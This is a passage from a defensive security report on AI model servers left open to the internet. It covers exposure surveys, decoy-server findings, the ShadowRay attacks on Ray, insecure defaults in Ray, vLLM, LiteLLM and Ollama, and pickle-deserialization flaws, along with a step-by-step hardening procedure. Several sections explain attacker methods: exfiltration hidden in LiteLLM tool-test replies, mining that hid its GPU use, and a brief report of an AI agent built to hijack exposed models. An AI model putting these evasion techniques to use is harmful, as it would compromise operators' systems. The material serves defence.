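| 155,423 (Hou and colleagues) | Index as of 20 April 2025 | Search of FOFA, an index similar to Shodan | Sample of 384, of which 80 per cent responded |
| 1,139 (Cisco) | September 2025 | Shodan search and Cisco's own tool | About 20 per cent had models open to outsiders |
| 21,100, or 10,600 without likely decoys (Censys) | One day in September 2025 | Censys' own scan of all ports | Two prompts, with answers from 1,500 servers |
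| 175,108 (SentinelLABS) | 293 days, published January 2026 | All addresses seen in repeated scans | No separate figure |
| 12,269 (LeakIX) | February 2026 | LeakIX's own continuous scan | Only servers without authentication count |
| More than 25,000 (insecurestack) | April 2026 | Shodan search | Direct queries to 254 servers in the EU |
| About 300,000 (Cyera, in NewMaxx) | May 2026 | Estimate | Unclear |
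| 7,675 (Rapid7, in Cornelißen) | 10 November 2026 | Rapid7's own scan | Model lists read without a credential, no prompts sent |

The differences between rows can't be read as growth or decline. The number of exposed servers probably did not double between February and April 2026, and it almost certainly did not fall by 97 per cent between May and November. Repeated counts by one organisation are better evidence of change. In July, *Censys Finds AI/LLM Tool Exposures Up More Than 60%* (Underhill, 2026) reported that Censys had found a rise of more than 60 per cent in exposures of AI tools over nine months. That figure covers many tools besides Ollama, and a tool that is reachable from the internet may still require a password.

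The same rule applies to an operator that tracks its own exposure. If it starts scanning more ports, its count of open services may rise even though the services haven't changed, so it should run the old and new scans side by side once.

### A survey of 320,102 services

Hou and colleagues looked beyond Ollama to 15 programs for running or building on language models, including vLLM, Jupyter and the image generator ComfyUI. They wrote a search for each program, based on its usual port, page title or headers, and checked some of the results by hand. On 20 April 2025 FOFA listed 320,102 matching services. They then took 158 API paths from the programs' documentation and sent requests to a random sample of services for each program, except for two programs whose APIs vary too much between installations.

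At least 129,811 of the services, just over 40 per cent, used plain HTTP. Anyone who can observe the traffic to such a service can read the prompts and any key sent with them. But encryption alone would not keep strangers out, because they can open an encrypted connection too.

The programs differed widely in how often they responded to requests without a credential. Of the 384 Ollama services in the sample, 309 responded (80 per cent). The share was 16 per cent for Gradio, which makes web pages for trying out models, 14 per cent for Jupyter, 11 per cent for ComfyUI, 3 per cent for vLLM and 0.5 per cent for Open WebUI. Sampling error could shift the Ollama figure by about four percentage points either way. Llamafile's share was also about 80 per cent, but FOFA listed only 39 copies of it.

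A response does not always mean that an outsider can do harm. The only Jupyter path that responded gives the version number. The paths for files and running code did not respond, so the 14 per cent is not the share of notebooks that strangers could control. Ollama's path for deleting models responded in 28 per cent of cases, but the researchers sent only harmless requests, so they did not establish that deletion would have worked. insecurestack tested deletion on its own server, and Ollama removed the model without requiring a credential.

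Low rates are just as hard to interpret. Hou and colleagues attribute them to stricter protection, and many services did refuse access. But some replied that the path did not exist, which could also mean that FOFA had misidentified the program or that its record was out of date. The total number of services is uncertain too. One domain accounted for 6,206 services on only two addresses, and the method includes no step to remove decoys, which could be among the 88,257 services hosted by Amazon. The study is therefore better evidence of differences between programs than of how many real machines were exposed.

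*The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports another survey, by the company Mysterium VPN, which found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, only 2 per cent of them with an HTTP authentication gate. The other 98 per cent were not necessarily open, because many programs load a public login page first and check the password or key themselves, which a test for an HTTP gate can miss. The important result in an inventory is whether the service does useful work for a caller without a credential.

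### What decoy servers record

Hammouchi and Lenzini ran their decoy, InferD, for eight weeks between May and July 2026. It imitates 14 services, including Ollama, LiteLLM and Jupyter, by returning prepared answers, and it never runs a model or anything a visitor sends. It recorded 24,192 requests from 2,342 source addresses. Of these addresses, 71 per cent sent a single request, and 64 per cent of all requests were for a list of models or the front page. Many visitors were known scanning services.

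The credential-harvesting code described earlier arrived in 601 of these requests, or 2.5 per cent, so an alert based on the number of requests would probably have missed it. Its second version appeared three days after the first, from a different network, and added searches of Microsoft's cloud. All three addresses that sent the code used the same unusual software identifier. This suggests a shared tool that someone was still developing, but not necessarily a single attacker.

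InferD was a single decoy in one location, while Lenhard's network had 14 decoys, which imitated only LiteLLM, vLLM and Ollama and received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses in four weeks. That is about 7,600 requests per decoy each week, against about 3,000 for InferD. The two projects ran at different times and on different networks, and either difference could explain the gap. They agree more closely on what visitors wanted. About three quarters of the requests to Lenhard's decoys were for model lists, version numbers and similar information, and requests to generate text came from only about 6 per cent of addresses. Lenhard's company sells fraud detection, so it has an interest in the subject, but this result makes the traffic sound less alarming.

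InferD is weakest against the most capable attackers. A real model takes seconds to answer, while the decoy replies in milliseconds and can't solve problems it has no prepared answer for. An attacker who notices this may leave. The decoy recorded no use of its planted false credentials and no long sessions by AI agents. Hammouchi and Lenzini treat this as a limit of their short deployment rather than a sign that such attacks are rare.

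### Why outbound monitoring can miss stolen data

Many companies look for theft by monitoring the connections their servers open. Malware often sends stolen data to a machine the attacker controls, so a connection from a model server to an unknown address is suspicious.

The code sent to InferD would not have needed an outgoing connection to steal credentials. LiteLLM has a function that checks whether an external tool works, and the caller can specify the command that starts the tool. On a real gateway, the attacker's command would have collected the credentials and written them into the description of an invented tool. The gateway would then have returned that description to the caller in a normal reply. Because the attacker opened the connection, monitoring outgoing connections would have shown only a server answering a request.

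Defenders can guard against this kind of theft by allowing only administrators to reach the gateway's test functions. To detect it, they can set an alert for when the gateway starts a command shell or another program it doesn't normally use. They can also search replies for text that looks like a key. A network device can't read encrypted replies, so this check has to run in the gateway or in a proxy that handles the encryption. It should record that it found a match without copying the key, so that the alert log doesn't also contain credentials. Audit logs in the cloud account can show when a gateway suddenly reads secrets it has never used before. Searching requests for the address of the cloud metadata service would not have helped, since the captured code assembled that address only when it ran.

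Outbound filtering is still worthwhile because other attacks depend on outgoing connections. Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Using Ollama's Model Downloader as a Server-Side Weapon* describes a campaign that asks Ollama to download a model from an address the attackers choose. From the connection, the attackers learn that the server accepts commands from strangers and can reach the internet. Zenity Labs recommends blocking outgoing traffic by default and watching for unauthorised use of the /api/pull and /api/push paths. Blocking by default means staff must request permission for each new source of models. If downloads keep failing, someone may remove the filter, so the list of permitted sources needs an owner who responds quickly.

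### Signs of abuse

In its November 2026 scan, Rapid7 found signs of access by strangers on 4,209 of 7,675 open Ollama servers (54.8 per cent). It looked only at the names in each server's model list. When a stranger downloads or creates a model, its name stays in the list until someone deletes it. One server can have several of these traces, which Cornelißen summarises.

| Trace in the model list | Servers | What it may mean |
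|---|---|---|
| Names such as zzvitals-beacon or verif_sys, some with the server's own address | 3,091 | Someone tested whether the server accepts commands |
| Models from a bare IP address and port | 1,817 | The server downloaded something from a stranger's machine, unless the team keeps its own models there |
| Models from free tunnels or disposable storage | 1,721 | The same, though a developer may have used them for a test |
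| The names gpt-4o, gpt-4 or claude-3-opus | 1,190 | Probably small models under a false name, which an owner might also create for software that expects these names |
| Encoded paths to files, such as the password file | 55 | Someone tried to read files from the server, perhaps without success |

The 54.8 per cent figure therefore depends on how model names are interpreted, as Ransomfeed's *I server Ollama esposti mostrano segni di attività non autorizzate* also notes. It could be too high if owners created some of the models themselves, or too low because intruders can delete the models they create or use existing ones, which adds nothing to the list. Some markers from June were still there in November, so the owners had apparently not looked at their lists for five months.

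The team should first compare the server's model list with the models it installed. Missing models and changes to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, can also be signs of abuse. Even if the list shows nothing unusual, the server may still have been abused. Nobody should start an unknown model or open an address that appears in its name.

Unexpected charges can also be a sign of abuse. On 79 per cent of the servers, the models listed included at least one that runs in Ollama's cloud. If the owner has signed in on such a server, strangers could use the owner's account without exploiting any flaw. Rapid7 sent no prompts, so the number of servers that were signed in is unknown. For other paid models, the operator can set a daily spending limit and an alert well below it. A monthly limit can still allow a large loss in one day, but a daily limit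 that is too low stops legitimate work.

Attackers who gain control of the machine itself leave different traces. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes attacks on LiteLLM gateways in which intruders collected credentials, mined cryptocurrency and set up ways to return. In October, *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) reported on an AI agent built to take over exposed models and use them for credential theft and mining. Operators should therefore look for accelerators that are busy when no job is scheduled, unfamiliar programs, and new user accounts, login keys or scheduled tasks. High use alone is weak evidence of abuse on a shared cluster, so monitoring has to link each busy GPU to a job and its owner.

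### Responding to a hit

A suspicious model name may have an innocent explanation, so the owner should first check whether someone on the team created it. If nobody can explain the entry, Rapid7 advises treating the server as compromised. The response should then follow a fixed order, because an intruder who still controls the machine would also get any replacement credentials.

1. Isolate the server. Disconnect it from the network but leave it running, since its memory may hold evidence that disappears when the power goes off. On a rented machine, block all traffic in both directions and check that existing connections have ended, because some firewalls apply a new rule only to new connections. At $3 per GPU-hour, a server with eight GPUs costs $576 for each day it is out of use. If that makes people hesitate, a manager should approve the cost in advance.

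2. Preserve the evidence. Save the model list, the logs and a copy of the disk, and of the memory if someone has the tools and skill. Do this before deleting anything, including the suspicious model. According to LeakIX, Ollama does not log requests by default, so the only record of who connected may be in a proxy or the cloud provider's network logs. Providers may keep these for a limited time. The copies contain the same keys and prompts as the server and need at least as much protection.

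3. Replace the credentials from a clean device. Include everything in environment variables, configuration files and other files the service could read, as well as keys that callers sent to it. If the server was signed in to Ollama, revoke its key there and look for use that nobody can explain. If an intruder is already using a key, revoke it at once, even if the evidence is incomplete. Afterwards, try each old key. If one still works, this step has failed.

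4. Rebuild the server from a trusted image. Deleting the strange model is not enough, because the intruder may have changed other things. Download the models again from their original source or compare them with trusted checksums, and review the old configuration line by line, since it probably contains the setting that exposed the server. Before reconnecting the machine, repeat the tests from inside and outside. If the new server answers without a credential, someone has copied the old mistake.

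5. Check every system the server could reach, starting as soon as the server is isolated. Rapid7 found embedding models, which turn text into numbers for search, on 28 per cent of the open servers, and suspects that many were connected to internal documents. If personal data may be involved, tell the data protection officer immediately. Where the EU's data protection law requires a report to the authorities, the organisation generally has 72 hours from the time it learns of the breach, and rebuilding the server does not stop the clock.

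## Default settings that leave services open to anyone

Many services in an inventory are open because nobody changed their default settings. An operator can usually fix this with a few lines of configuration, but may not notice the problem because the service works just as well without the fix. In the best-documented case, attackers have hijacked Ray clusters through an open job interface since 2023, and Ray's developers didn't require a token on every cluster until version 2.61.

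### How services come to be open

Some services are open to anyone by default. LiteLLM's documentation shows the gateway running on 0.0.0.0, port 4000. Until a fix in 2026, a LiteLLM gateway without a configured key also treated every caller as an administrator.

Other services are safe by default but become open when the operator takes a documented step. Ollama, for example, becomes open when someone changes the address it listens on from 127.0.0.1 to 0.0.0.0 to reach it from a second computer.

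Containers make it easy to expose a service by accident. A program that listens on 127.0.0.1 inside a container normally can't be reached from outside it, so container images often listen on every address and rely on whoever starts the container to restrict access. Docker publishes a port on all of the host's networks unless the command names an address. The options `-p 11434:11434` and `-p 127.0.0.1:11434:11434` look similar, but only the second limits access to the host itself.

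A third group of services has a password or key that protects only some functions, or applies only when the program is started in certain ways. These services are the hardest to find because a test of the main function is refused, as expected. vLLM's API key is the clearest example.

### Current access defaults

The table covers four programs. Its vLLM row combines the project's documentation with *Configuring API key authentication*, a guide from the software company Red Hat to its packaged version of vLLM.

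| Program and version | Address and port | Authentication by default | Encryption by default | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ray before 2.52.0 | Port 8265 for the dashboard and jobs; `--dashboard-host` sets the address | None, and no built-in option | None | Upgrade |
| Ray 2.52 to 2.58 | Same | Optional token, off | None; the token travels in plain text | Create a token and set `RAY_AUTH_MODE=token` on every machine |
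| Ray 2.59 and 2.60 | Same | On when a script starts a local cluster; `ray start --head` without a token starts an open one | Same | Same |
| Ray 2.61 | Same | Token required on every cluster | Same | Copy the token to every machine, and make sure nobody has set `RAY_AUTH_MODE=disabled` |
| vLLM | Port 8000 | None; an optional key covers some routes | None; TLS is optional | Set a key, and put a proxy with a list of allowed routes in front |
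| LiteLLM | 0.0.0.0, port 4000 | None unless the operator sets a master key | None in the documented example | Set a long random key, bind to a private address and upgrade |
| Ollama, installed directly on a machine | 127.0.0.1, port 11434 | None | None | Keep the address, and use an authenticating proxy for remote access |

Documentation usually describes the newest version, which may not be the installed one. Ray's installation guide already lists version 2.61.0, but the newest release on PyPI, Python's public package index, was 2.60.1 in late November 2026. The guide also warns about an old set of container images, rayproject/ray-ml. Their "latest" label has pointed to Ray 2.30.0 since that version came out, so a build that pulls the "latest" image installs a version of Ray without any authentication and shows no error.

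For any other program, such as the inference server Triton, Jupyter, MLflow or Kubeflow (a set of machine-learning tools for Kubernetes), the operator can establish the default directly in about an hour:

1. Start the program with no optional settings on a spare machine that holds no real data or keys and that outsiders can't reach.
2. Run `ss -ltn` on that machine to list the addresses and ports on which programs are listening. An entry with 0.0.0.0, an asterisk or [::] means every network. If the program runs in a container, look at the host's list as well as the container's.
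3. From a second machine, request something harmless on each port without a credential, such as a version number or a list of models.
4. Repeat the test with the company's own container image and configuration files, which may override the default in either direction.
5. Write down the version next to the result, and test again after each upgrade.

### Ray's open job interface

Before version 2.52.0, Ray's job service ran the commands it received and had no built-in way to check who sent them. A vulnerability record, CVE-2023-48022, describes this as a flaw that lets strangers run code.

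Ray's maintainers dispute CVE-2023-48022. In November 2023 they said that Ray is meant to run submitted code and depends on a security boundary outside the cluster. They therefore didn't publish a fix, so a scanner that reports the CVE can't list a fixed version.

Attackers were already using the interface. In March 2024, researchers at Oligo Security published their investigation of the first campaign, which they named ShadowRay, with evidence of attacks going back to September 2023. They had found thousands of exposed Ray servers. On some, attackers mined cryptocurrency, stole secrets and copied data from live AI workloads. The losses are unknown. The figure of almost $1 billion often attached to the campaign is an estimate of what the exposed machines would cost to rent for a year, according to AI Engineer's *Your LLM Stack Is a 2008 Database With Better Marketing* (2026), a conference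 talk published with editorial notes.

Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025), in *ShadowRay 2.0*, describe a second campaign through the same interface. Oligo discovered it in November 2025, but it may have begun in September 2024. The attackers sent many servers a small job that told each one to contact an address they controlled, so they could identify the servers that ran strangers' commands. They then searched for processors, GPUs and cloud credentials. Ray shows the error messages of failed jobs, so the attackers could see why a command had failed and correct it.

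The attackers spread using Ray's own scheduler, which can place a job on a particular machine. Their program listed every machine in the cluster and submitted one job to each. They didn't need a flaw in the other machines, because a Ray cluster treats all its machines as one computer.

Several of their habits are useful to defenders, because they explain why ordinary monitoring missed the intrusion:

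- The mining jobs took about 60 per cent of the processors, leaving enough for the owner's work to continue.
- Ray's dashboard showed no GPU use while a hidden program occupied 23.9 GB of GPU memory. Operators should therefore compare Ray's figures with those of the GPU driver, which `nvidia-smi` displays.
- A scheduled task downloaded the attackers' program again every 15 minutes. An administrator who only stopped the mining program would have seen it return.
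- The programs had names that resembled parts of the operating system. Ray's job history was a better guide, since it still contained the submitted commands.

GitLab removed the attackers' account on 5 November after Oligo reported it, but by 10 November the attackers were distributing the same kind of program from GitHub. Blocking a known download address would have helped for only a few days. Lumelsky and Elbaz counted more than 230,000 exposed Ray servers, but that total includes decoys, and they had confirmed only some of the rest as vulnerable or compromised. Oligo sells software that monitors running programs. The submitted jobs and the attackers' own files are stronger evidence than the server total.

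### From an optional token to a required one

Ray 2.52.0, released on 26 November 2025, introduced token authentication, which requires every machine and user of the cluster to present a shared secret. It was off unless the operator set `RAY_AUTH_MODE=token`. A day later a new record, GitLab's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025), classified that default itself as a vulnerability and rated its severity 9.8 out of 10. VulnCheck, a company that publishes vulnerability records, rates it 9.3 on a newer scale and credits the researcher Jonathan Leitschuh. Both descriptions assume the attacker can already reach the interface, and Ray's maintainers say the operator should prevent that access.

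GitLab's record lists versions up to 2.52.0 as affected, but the default stayed the same in later versions, and in August 2026 Ray's developers still called the token opt-in. A scanner that relies on this version range would stop reporting the problem after an upgrade to 2.53.0, even though the cluster would be as open as before.

On 17 August 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added a different Ray flaw, CVE-2025-62593, to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit. It gave federal agencies until 20 August to act, one of the shortest periods it sets, according to The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch*. TWCERT/CC's *8/17至8/23 Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog(KEV)週報*, a weekly summary from Taiwan's computer emergency team, also includes the entry. A listing means that attacks have been confirmed, but it does not include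 the number of victims.

This flaw can affect even people who run Ray only on a laptop and never expose it to a network. Saglam (2026) explains it in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*, written for Anyscale, the company behind Ray. Ray tried to reject requests from web pages by checking the name a browser sends to identify itself, but scripts in Firefox and Safari can change that name. An attacker could combine this with DNS rebinding, a technique that makes a browser treat a hostile website and a local service as the same site. The attacker could then run commands on the laptop of a developer who opened a malicious page or was merely shown a malicious advertisement.

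Listening on 127.0.0.1 did not prevent the attack, because the browser runs on the same machine. Ray 2.52.0 corrected the check. A token also stops the attack, since the web page can't read it. Up to version 2.53.0, the new protection covered requests that create or change something but not those that delete, so a web page could still delete jobs or shut down Ray's serving component, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2271* (2026). Version 2.54.0 fixed this.

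Ray's developers then changed the default in two stages. In versions 2.59 and 2.60, a script that starts its own local cluster creates and uses a token automatically. The command `ray start --head`, which people use to build a cluster by hand, turns authentication on only if it finds an existing token. Otherwise, according to Ray's documentation for these versions, it starts an open cluster and logs a warning. Workers ignore the token unless the operator sets `RAY_AUTH_MODE=token`, so a worker may fail to join a protected cluster even when the right token is on its disk.

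From version 2.61, every Ray cluster requires a token, and `ray start --head` stops with an error if there is none. An operator can still turn this requirement off by setting `RAY_AUTH_MODE=disabled`, which is also the quickest way to get a cluster working again when an upgrade breaks it because someone forgot to distribute the token. A pipeline can automatically search configuration files for that setting to find clusters where someone has turned the requirement off.

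To test whether a cluster is open, an operator can submit a harmless job from a machine that has never held the token. According to Ray's guide for Kubernetes, this should return an error with the words "Missing authentication token". Ray's tools automatically use any token they find in the user's home directory, so a successful job from an administrator's laptop doesn't show whether the cluster is open.

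### Who should build the network boundary

Ray's *Security* argues for running Ray on a trusted network. Ray is designed to run any code it receives and can't distinguish an experiment from an attack. It has no access controls for the people who share a cluster, so authentication would limit who gets in but not the damage they could do. The guide makes "platform providers" responsible for the network, since they supply the machines and can better control the traffic between them. Developers can start Ray on a laptop without setting up accounts.

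This arrangement works if somebody fills the provider's role. Red Hat's OpenShift AI 3.0, a platform for running AI software on Kubernetes, does so for its customers. According to Red Hat, the platform keeps network traffic within each Ray cluster, encrypts and authenticates connections between its parts, and links the dashboard to the platform's own login.

Many users have no such provider. In the forum thread *Security best practice for ray tune with on-premise cluster*, a user of Ray 2.6 with a few GPU machines correctly understood that any computer on the network could run code on the cluster. But the user found no way to limit the network interfaces on which Ray listened, and setting firewall rules required administrator rights that only the system manager had. One case can't show how common the problem is, but it shows that the person who starts Ray may understand the warning and still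 be unable to follow it.

People also assume that these services have a login. In the AI Engineer talk, Lovina Dmello, who works on deep-learning infrastructure at NVIDIA, attributed the first ShadowRay attacks to operators forgetting to turn on authentication. According to a correction in the published notes, Ray had no authentication to turn on in 2023. If a specialist can make this mistake, a documented warning is a weak safeguard for everyone else.

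Convenience is also a weaker argument for open defaults now that Ray automatically creates a token for a local cluster, since this shows that easy local use never really required an open interface. The extra work falls mainly on clusters of several machines, where someone has to copy the token to each machine and every user. Upgrading without preparation will stop jobs. These problems seem minor compared with a hijacked cluster, and Ray's developers evidently agreed.

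Other suppliers are moving in this direction. *Cloudflare AI Gateway Makes Authentication One-Way* (2026) reports that new gateways from the network company Cloudflare require authentication, and that customers can't turn it off through the dashboard or the API. This prevents the hasty workaround that Ray still permits, but it also means customers can't quickly restore access by turning authentication off if a key change goes wrong.

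Ray's maintainers are still right that a token can't replace the network boundary. The token doesn't expire, and Ray stores it as plain text and sends it unencrypted over HTTP. Every machine in a cluster holds the same token, so anyone who copies it from a single worker can control the whole cluster. Replacing it requires restarting the cluster. Operators should therefore use both a token and a network boundary, and encrypt any connection that leaves the machine.

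### The gap in vLLM's API key

vLLM's key has a different weakness, since paths such as /invocations and /pause work without it. Red Hat's guide tests only a protected path. It tells the operator to send a request to /v1/chat/completions, and to expect code 401 without a key and 403 with a wrong one. Red Hat itself calls the key basic protection rather than a complete solution.

A firewall that filters by address and port doesn't protect the unprotected paths either. vLLM's documentation recommends blocking every incoming connection except those to the API server's port. This is good advice for the internal ports, but the unprotected paths are on the same port as the protected ones, so the firewall can't distinguish a request to /v1/chat/completions from one to /pause. Only something that reads the request can do that, such as a proxy with a list of allowed paths.

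OSV's *CVE-2026-48746* (2026) describes a way to bypass the key on the protected paths as well, in older versions from 0.3.0 until 0.22.0. The flaw lay in how the web server and a library interpreted requests, so an ordinary request without a key would probably still have been refused. Operators therefore need to check the version as well as test the server.

An LLM gateway in front of vLLM can expose endpoints that a proxy blocks. LiteLLM, for example, has a pass-through feature that forwards requests under /vllm to the server behind it. According to its documentation, the feature supports all vLLM endpoints, so anyone with a suitable gateway key might be able to reach /pause. Operators should include the pass-through paths in the test if they use this feature, or leave it off if their applications only need to send prompts.

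### Default keys on LiteLLM gateways

Cohen and Shriki (2026), in *Off Guard*, describe Wiz's scan of public LiteLLM gateways in more detail. Their figure of 9.6 per cent includes gateways that required no key, so some of the 294 that The Hacker News described as accepting the example key may have required no key. Because the scan covered only gateways on the public internet, it doesn't measure how many private ones have the same setting. Owners of private gateways may have been less careful because they felt safe behind a firewall.

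Cohen and Shriki also examined what a stranger could do with such a gateway besides spending the owner's money on model requests. LiteLLM lets administrators write their own checks on prompts and answers as Python code, which the gateway runs. A flaw in this feature, CVE-2026-59821, allowed an administrator's code to take over the machine with full privileges. LiteLLM's developers have fixed the flaw, but on an unpatched gateway with the example key, anyone on the internet could act as an administrator and exploit it.

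Another feature of the LiteLLM gateway forwards requests to any address an administrator enters, including addresses inside the company's network. An intruder with administrator access can use it to obtain the cloud credentials of the machine LiteLLM runs on. LiteLLM's developers don't regard this as a vulnerability and haven't changed it, so operators have to prevent such attacks by protecting the administrator key and restricting the gateway's outgoing connections.

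Even a LiteLLM gateway with a strong key could be partly open, because LiteLLM uses a separate check for MCP (Model Context Protocol), a standard way to connect models to tools such as databases and code repositories. The gateway was supposed to pass unfamiliar tokens on to the tool's own login service. Because of a flaw, CVE-2026-59822, it instead accepted any text as a valid token and opened a session. An intruder's access then depended on which tools the company had made available to all users. Cohen and Shriki confirmed the flaw on hundreds of public gateways, and Wiz's decoy servers recorded attacks that used it.

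A test without a token might have missed this flaw, because the faulty code ran only when a request contained one. Operators should therefore test every path twice, once with no credential and once with an invented one.

To fix a gateway, the operator installs a current version, replaces the master key with a long random one, and makes the start-up script fail if the key is missing or matches the example. If the gateway was reachable while it used the old key, the operator should also treat the provider keys stored there as stolen and look for unfamiliar checks, tools and forwarding addresses in the configuration.

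### Correcting one server from start to finish

Suppose a company runs vLLM on one machine to serve a chat application on another. The vLLM server listens on all of its machine's network interfaces and is partly protected by an API key. The company can correct this in a few hours by putting nginx, a widely used web server that can act as a proxy, in front of vLLM.

The operator should run the test at the end of this procedure before changing anything. It should show that /invocations works without a key. If it doesn't, the test may be faulty, and its later results would be unreliable.

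1. Bind vLLM to a private address. Start it with `--host 127.0.0.1 --port 8000` and put a long random key in the environment variable VLLM_API_KEY. If vLLM runs in a container, let it listen on every address inside and publish the port as `127.0.0.1:8000:8000`. Then allow incoming connections only to the proxy's port, from the application's address, and to the port that administrators use. This firewall rule also covers vLLM's internal ports, which the `--host` setting may not. The chat application will stop working until the proxy is ready, so the operator should plan the change for a quiet hour.

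2. Set up the authenticating proxy. Give each application its own key, so that the company can revoke one without interrupting the rest. The proxy checks this key and replaces it with vLLM's key, which the applications never see. The following configuration also contains the settings for the next two steps. The words in capitals stand for real keys, and 10.0.0.5 for the machine's private address.

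```
map_hash_bucket_size 128;
map $http_authorization $caller {
    default              "";
    "Bearer CALLER_KEY"  "chat-app";
}
server {
    listen 10.0.0.5:8443 ssl;
    ssl_certificate      /etc/nginx/tls/server.crt;
    ssl_certificate_key  /etc/nginx/tls/server.key;

    if ($caller = "") { return 401; }

    location = /v1/chat/completions {
        proxy_pass http://127.0.0.1:8000/v1/chat/completions;
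        proxy_set_header Authorization "Bearer SERVER_KEY";
        proxy_buffering off;
        proxy_read_timeout 600s;
    }
    location / { return 404; }
}
```

This key comparison ignores case, so the keys should be long, random hexadecimal strings. `openssl rand -hex 32` generates one. The file now contains secrets, so only the administrator account should be able to read it.

3. List the allowed routes. The example allows one path and answers every other with code 404. Starting from a complete refusal is safer than blocking known dangerous paths, because a new vLLM version may add paths that nobody has thought to block. The list needs maintenance in return. If a developer starts using another function, such as embeddings, the application will receive 404 until someone adds the path. A line that allows everything under /v1 would avoid such requests but also admit functions that the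 application doesn't need.

4. Encrypt the connection. The proxy uses TLS with a certificate that the application has to trust, usually one from the company's own certificate authority. The unencrypted part of the route stays inside the machine. If the proxy runs on a separate machine instead, vLLM needs its own certificate too. The most common failure is an expired certificate, which stops the application all at once, so automatic renewal and an alert two weeks before the expiry date are worth setting up now. A developer who responds by turning off certificate checks in the application has removed much of the protection, because the application will then send its key to any machine that impersonates the server.

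5. Restrict outgoing traffic. Copy the model to the local disk, then block all new outgoing connections except those the server needs, such as the ones to the company's log server and its software mirror. Replies to incoming requests must still pass. Block the cloud metadata service too if the server doesn't need a cloud identity, and do it on the machine itself, since a cloud provider's firewall may not filter that address. If vLLM then fails to start, it may be trying to look up the model online, and giving it the local path usually solves this.

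6. Test every route. vLLM normally offers a machine-readable list of its paths at /openapi.json. The list can be incomplete, so add the paths named in the documentation. Use the method that each path expects, because a request with the wrong method produces an error that looks like a refusal. Run the test before the server takes real work. If the correction has failed, a request to /pause will stop the model.

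| Request | Expected result | What another result means |
|---|---|---|
| To port 8000 from another machine | No connection | vLLM still listens on the network, or the container publishes its port there |
| To the proxy, every path, without a key | 401 | The request got past the key check, even if the reply is an error such as 400, 405 or 422 |
| To the proxy, every path, with an invented key | 401 | The proxy accepts keys it shouldn't |
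| To /v1/chat/completions with the application's key | 200 and an answer | 401 or 403 suggests that the proxy has the wrong vLLM key; 502 suggests that vLLM isn't running |
| To every other path with the application's key | 404 | The list of routes is too broad |
| From the server to an outside address not on the list | No connection | The outgoing filter is missing or incomplete |

A 404 status code can come from either program, so the operator should also check vLLM's log. After the test, the log should contain the permitted request and none of the others.

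The proxy probably slows responses only slightly. Dmello puts the overhead of logins and input checks at under about 8 per cent, but doesn't name the hardware or the workload. The operator can measure the slowdown by sending the same prompts to port 8000 on the machine itself and then through the proxy. If answers that used to appear word by word now arrive all at once, something between the application and vLLM is still storing them before passing them on. If long answers always break off after the same number of seconds, the proxy or the application probably has a time limit.

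## Default settings that let data run as code

Some of the model files a server loads, and some of the messages its processes exchange, use pickle, a Python format that can run code when a program loads it. A proxy can control who sends requests to the server, but it doesn't check these files or messages.

### How loading a pickle runs code

A pickle is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object. Copying stored values isn't enough to rebuild some objects, so the format also has an instruction for calling a function. Programmers can choose that function by defining a `__reduce__` method on a class. Python calls the function while loading the pickle, as HOL's *CVE-2026-76850* explains in its account of a model server flaw.

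The following program saves an object and loads it again. It is harmless because the chosen function only displays a line of text.

```
import pickle

class Greeting:
    def __reduce__(self):
        return (print, ("This ran during loading",))

data = pickle.dumps(Greeting())
pickle.loads(data)
```

The last line displays "This ran during loading". The saved bytes contain only the name of the `print` function and the text, so they would have the same effect on a computer that doesn't have the `Greeting` class. An attacker would instead name a function that starts another program, which would have the same access to files, keys and networks as the process that loaded the pickle.

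Checking an object after loading it is too late to stop any code in it from running. LMDeploy, the model server in HOL's account, checked whether each message contained the expected type of object. But according to VulnCheck's *LMDeploy Remote Code Execution via Unsafe Pickle Deserialization*, it decoded the message first, so any code in the message had already run by the time of the check.

Ordinary PyTorch model files use function calls in a pickle to rebuild their tensors, the arrays of numbers that make up a model, so such a call isn't suspicious in itself. A safe loader therefore has to allow some functions and block others.

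### Where serving stacks run code from data

PyTorch's usual .pt, .pth and .bin model files contain a pickle, as do many models saved with scikit-learn, an older machine-learning library. Files from colleagues can be as dangerous as files from strangers. *CVE-2026-68772* (2026), a record from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, shows that the file replacement Hawkins described on cloud training platforms also works in the shared artifact store of ZenML 0.94.6, a machine-learning pipeline tool.

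A model repository can also supply code openly. Hugging Face's Transformers library, which many model servers use, doesn't include every model design, so some repositories contain Python files that define new ones. Transformers runs these files only if the user sets `trust_remote_code=True`. vLLM has a similar option, which is also off by default, but the setup instructions for new models often include turning it on. The server then runs whatever code is in the repository at each download, including any changes the owner has made since the last one. Storing the weights in a safe format doesn't prevent this, because the code is in a separate file.

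Developers often need to send Python objects between worker processes, and pickle can convert almost any object without extra work. This use of pickle is less obvious because nobody has to download anything. Many model servers send the pickled objects through ZeroMQ, a messaging library that doesn't authenticate senders unless the developer sets this up. Its Python version has a function, `recv_pyobj`, that receives a message and unpickles it in one step. If a server uses this function on an unauthenticated socket that accepts connections from other machines, anyone who can reach the socket can run code on the server.

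### How ShadowMQ spread

In 2024 researchers at Oligo Security, the company that investigated the attacks on Ray, found `recv_pyobj` on an unauthenticated socket in Llama Stack, Meta's software for building applications on its models. Their November 2025 report, *ShadowMQ*, describes how they then found the same combination in other projects and gives the pattern its name.

| Project | CVE | Response by the time of Oligo's report |
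|---|---|---|
| Meta Llama Stack | CVE-2024-50050 | JSON, a plain data format, replaced pickle in October 2024 |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | A newer engine without the flaw became the default in May 2025 |
| NVIDIA TensorRT-LLM | CVE-2025-23254 | A check of each message's origin, added in May 2025 |
| Modular Max Server | CVE-2025-60455 | MessagePack, a compact data format, replaced pickle in June 2025 |
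| SGLang | None listed | Incomplete fixes |
| Microsoft Sarathi-Serve | None listed | None; this research project was still vulnerable |

The flaw spread at least partly through copying. The vulnerable file in SGLang begins with the words "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular's developers borrowed from both projects. Oligo gives no comparable evidence for NVIDIA's software. NVIDIA's developers may have made the same mistake independently, since `recv_pyobj` makes it easy.

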